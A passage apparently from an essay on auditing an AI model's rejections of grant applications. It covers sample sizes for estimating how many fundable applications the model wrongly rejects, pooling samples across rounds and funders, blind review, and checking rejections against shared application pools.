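The limits are slightly too high because each sample covers a large part of the 200. An exact calculation for 60 readings lowers the limit from 10 to 8. That is still a weak guarantee, since losing 8 of the 100 fundable applications would be worse than the model's expected performance. The readings also use up 30 of the 100 hours saved.

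A clean result is also unlikely. If the model loses five or six fundable applications, as assumed, a sample of 60 would include at least one about 85% of the time. Finding one raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 16 of the 200. The funder should therefore decide in advance what rate it will accept. Otherwise it may treat the first mistake as proof that the model has failed, or explain it away. Sampling also lets the funder recover the fundable applications it finds, which would reduce the expected loss from five or six to about four.

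Combining several rounds gives a much better estimate, provided the funder keeps the same model, prompt and type of call. Suppose grantmakers read 60 rejections in each of five rounds and find 8 fundable applications among the 300. The share of rejected applications that are fundable is then probably between about 1% and 5%. A fund that holds one round a year would need five years to collect this sample, and it would probably have changed its model long before then. Small funders would learn faster if they ran the same model and pooled their samples.

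These limits hold only if grantmakers recognise every fundable application they read. If they recognise only 70%, the funder has to divide the limit by 0.7, so 60 readings that find no fundable application support a limit of about 7% instead of 5%. As in CRANE's reassessment, the grantmakers also shouldn't know that the model rejected these applications.

Funders that share applications could partly check a model's rejections at no extra cost. Lightcone Commons already brings in applications from grantmaking.ai, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed to new applicants in 2026. A funder that used a model to reject applications could count how many of them later won money from Lightcone's human evaluators. This works only while the funders judge separately. If they all used the same model for triage, an application it ranked low might never reach a human reader at any of them.
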